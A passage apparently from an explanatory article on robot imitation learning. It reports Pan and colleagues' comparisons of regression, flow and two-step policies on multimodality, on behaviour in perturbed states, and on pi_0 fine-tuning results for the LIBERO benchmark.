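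They attribute this to sparse data. With so many possible observations, two demonstrations rarely show conflicting actions in nearly the same situation, so even a policy with only one possible output per observation can fit both by changing its action sharply in response to small changes in the observation. In a kitchen task that can be done in several orders, regression policies varied the order about as much as flow policies did across 1,000 runs. Variety between runs is therefore weak evidence that a policy represents several options in any one context.

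They also tested the policies on slightly unfamiliar states, created by perturbing recorded trajectories in a task that requires hanging a tool precisely. They measured how much of each predicted action lay outside the space spanned by the demonstrator's actions in neighbouring states. Regression and flow policies had the same loss on held-out demonstrations, but the flow policy's actions stayed closer to this space. The actions of a simple two-step policy trained with squared error also stayed closer, which suggests that the benefit came from refining the action in stages rather than from learning a full distribution.

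This measure can't distinguish copying from blending, because a copied action and any average of the neighbours' actions both lie in the space those actions span. But the experiment shows again that policies with equal loss on the source distribution can behave differently outside it, even when the disturbance is small. Pan and colleagues do not know why refinement in stages has this effect.

They extended the comparison to $\pi_0$, a large pretrained robot model, which they fine-tuned on the 130 tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. On the hardest set of tasks, the success rate was 78.0% for the regression version, 81.6% for the flow version and 82.2% for the two-step version. On the three other sets, all three versions scored between 92% and 98%.

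Those scores measure performance on the fine-tuning tasks, so they don't show whether a large model copies or blends in an unfamiliar scene. The large robot policies that repeated a familiar task when given a new instruction may have retrieved a demonstration, or they may have used the scene to select a general skill and adapted its movements to the objects in view. Researchers with access to such a model's training trajectories could apply He and colleagues' similarity score to help distinguish these explanations.
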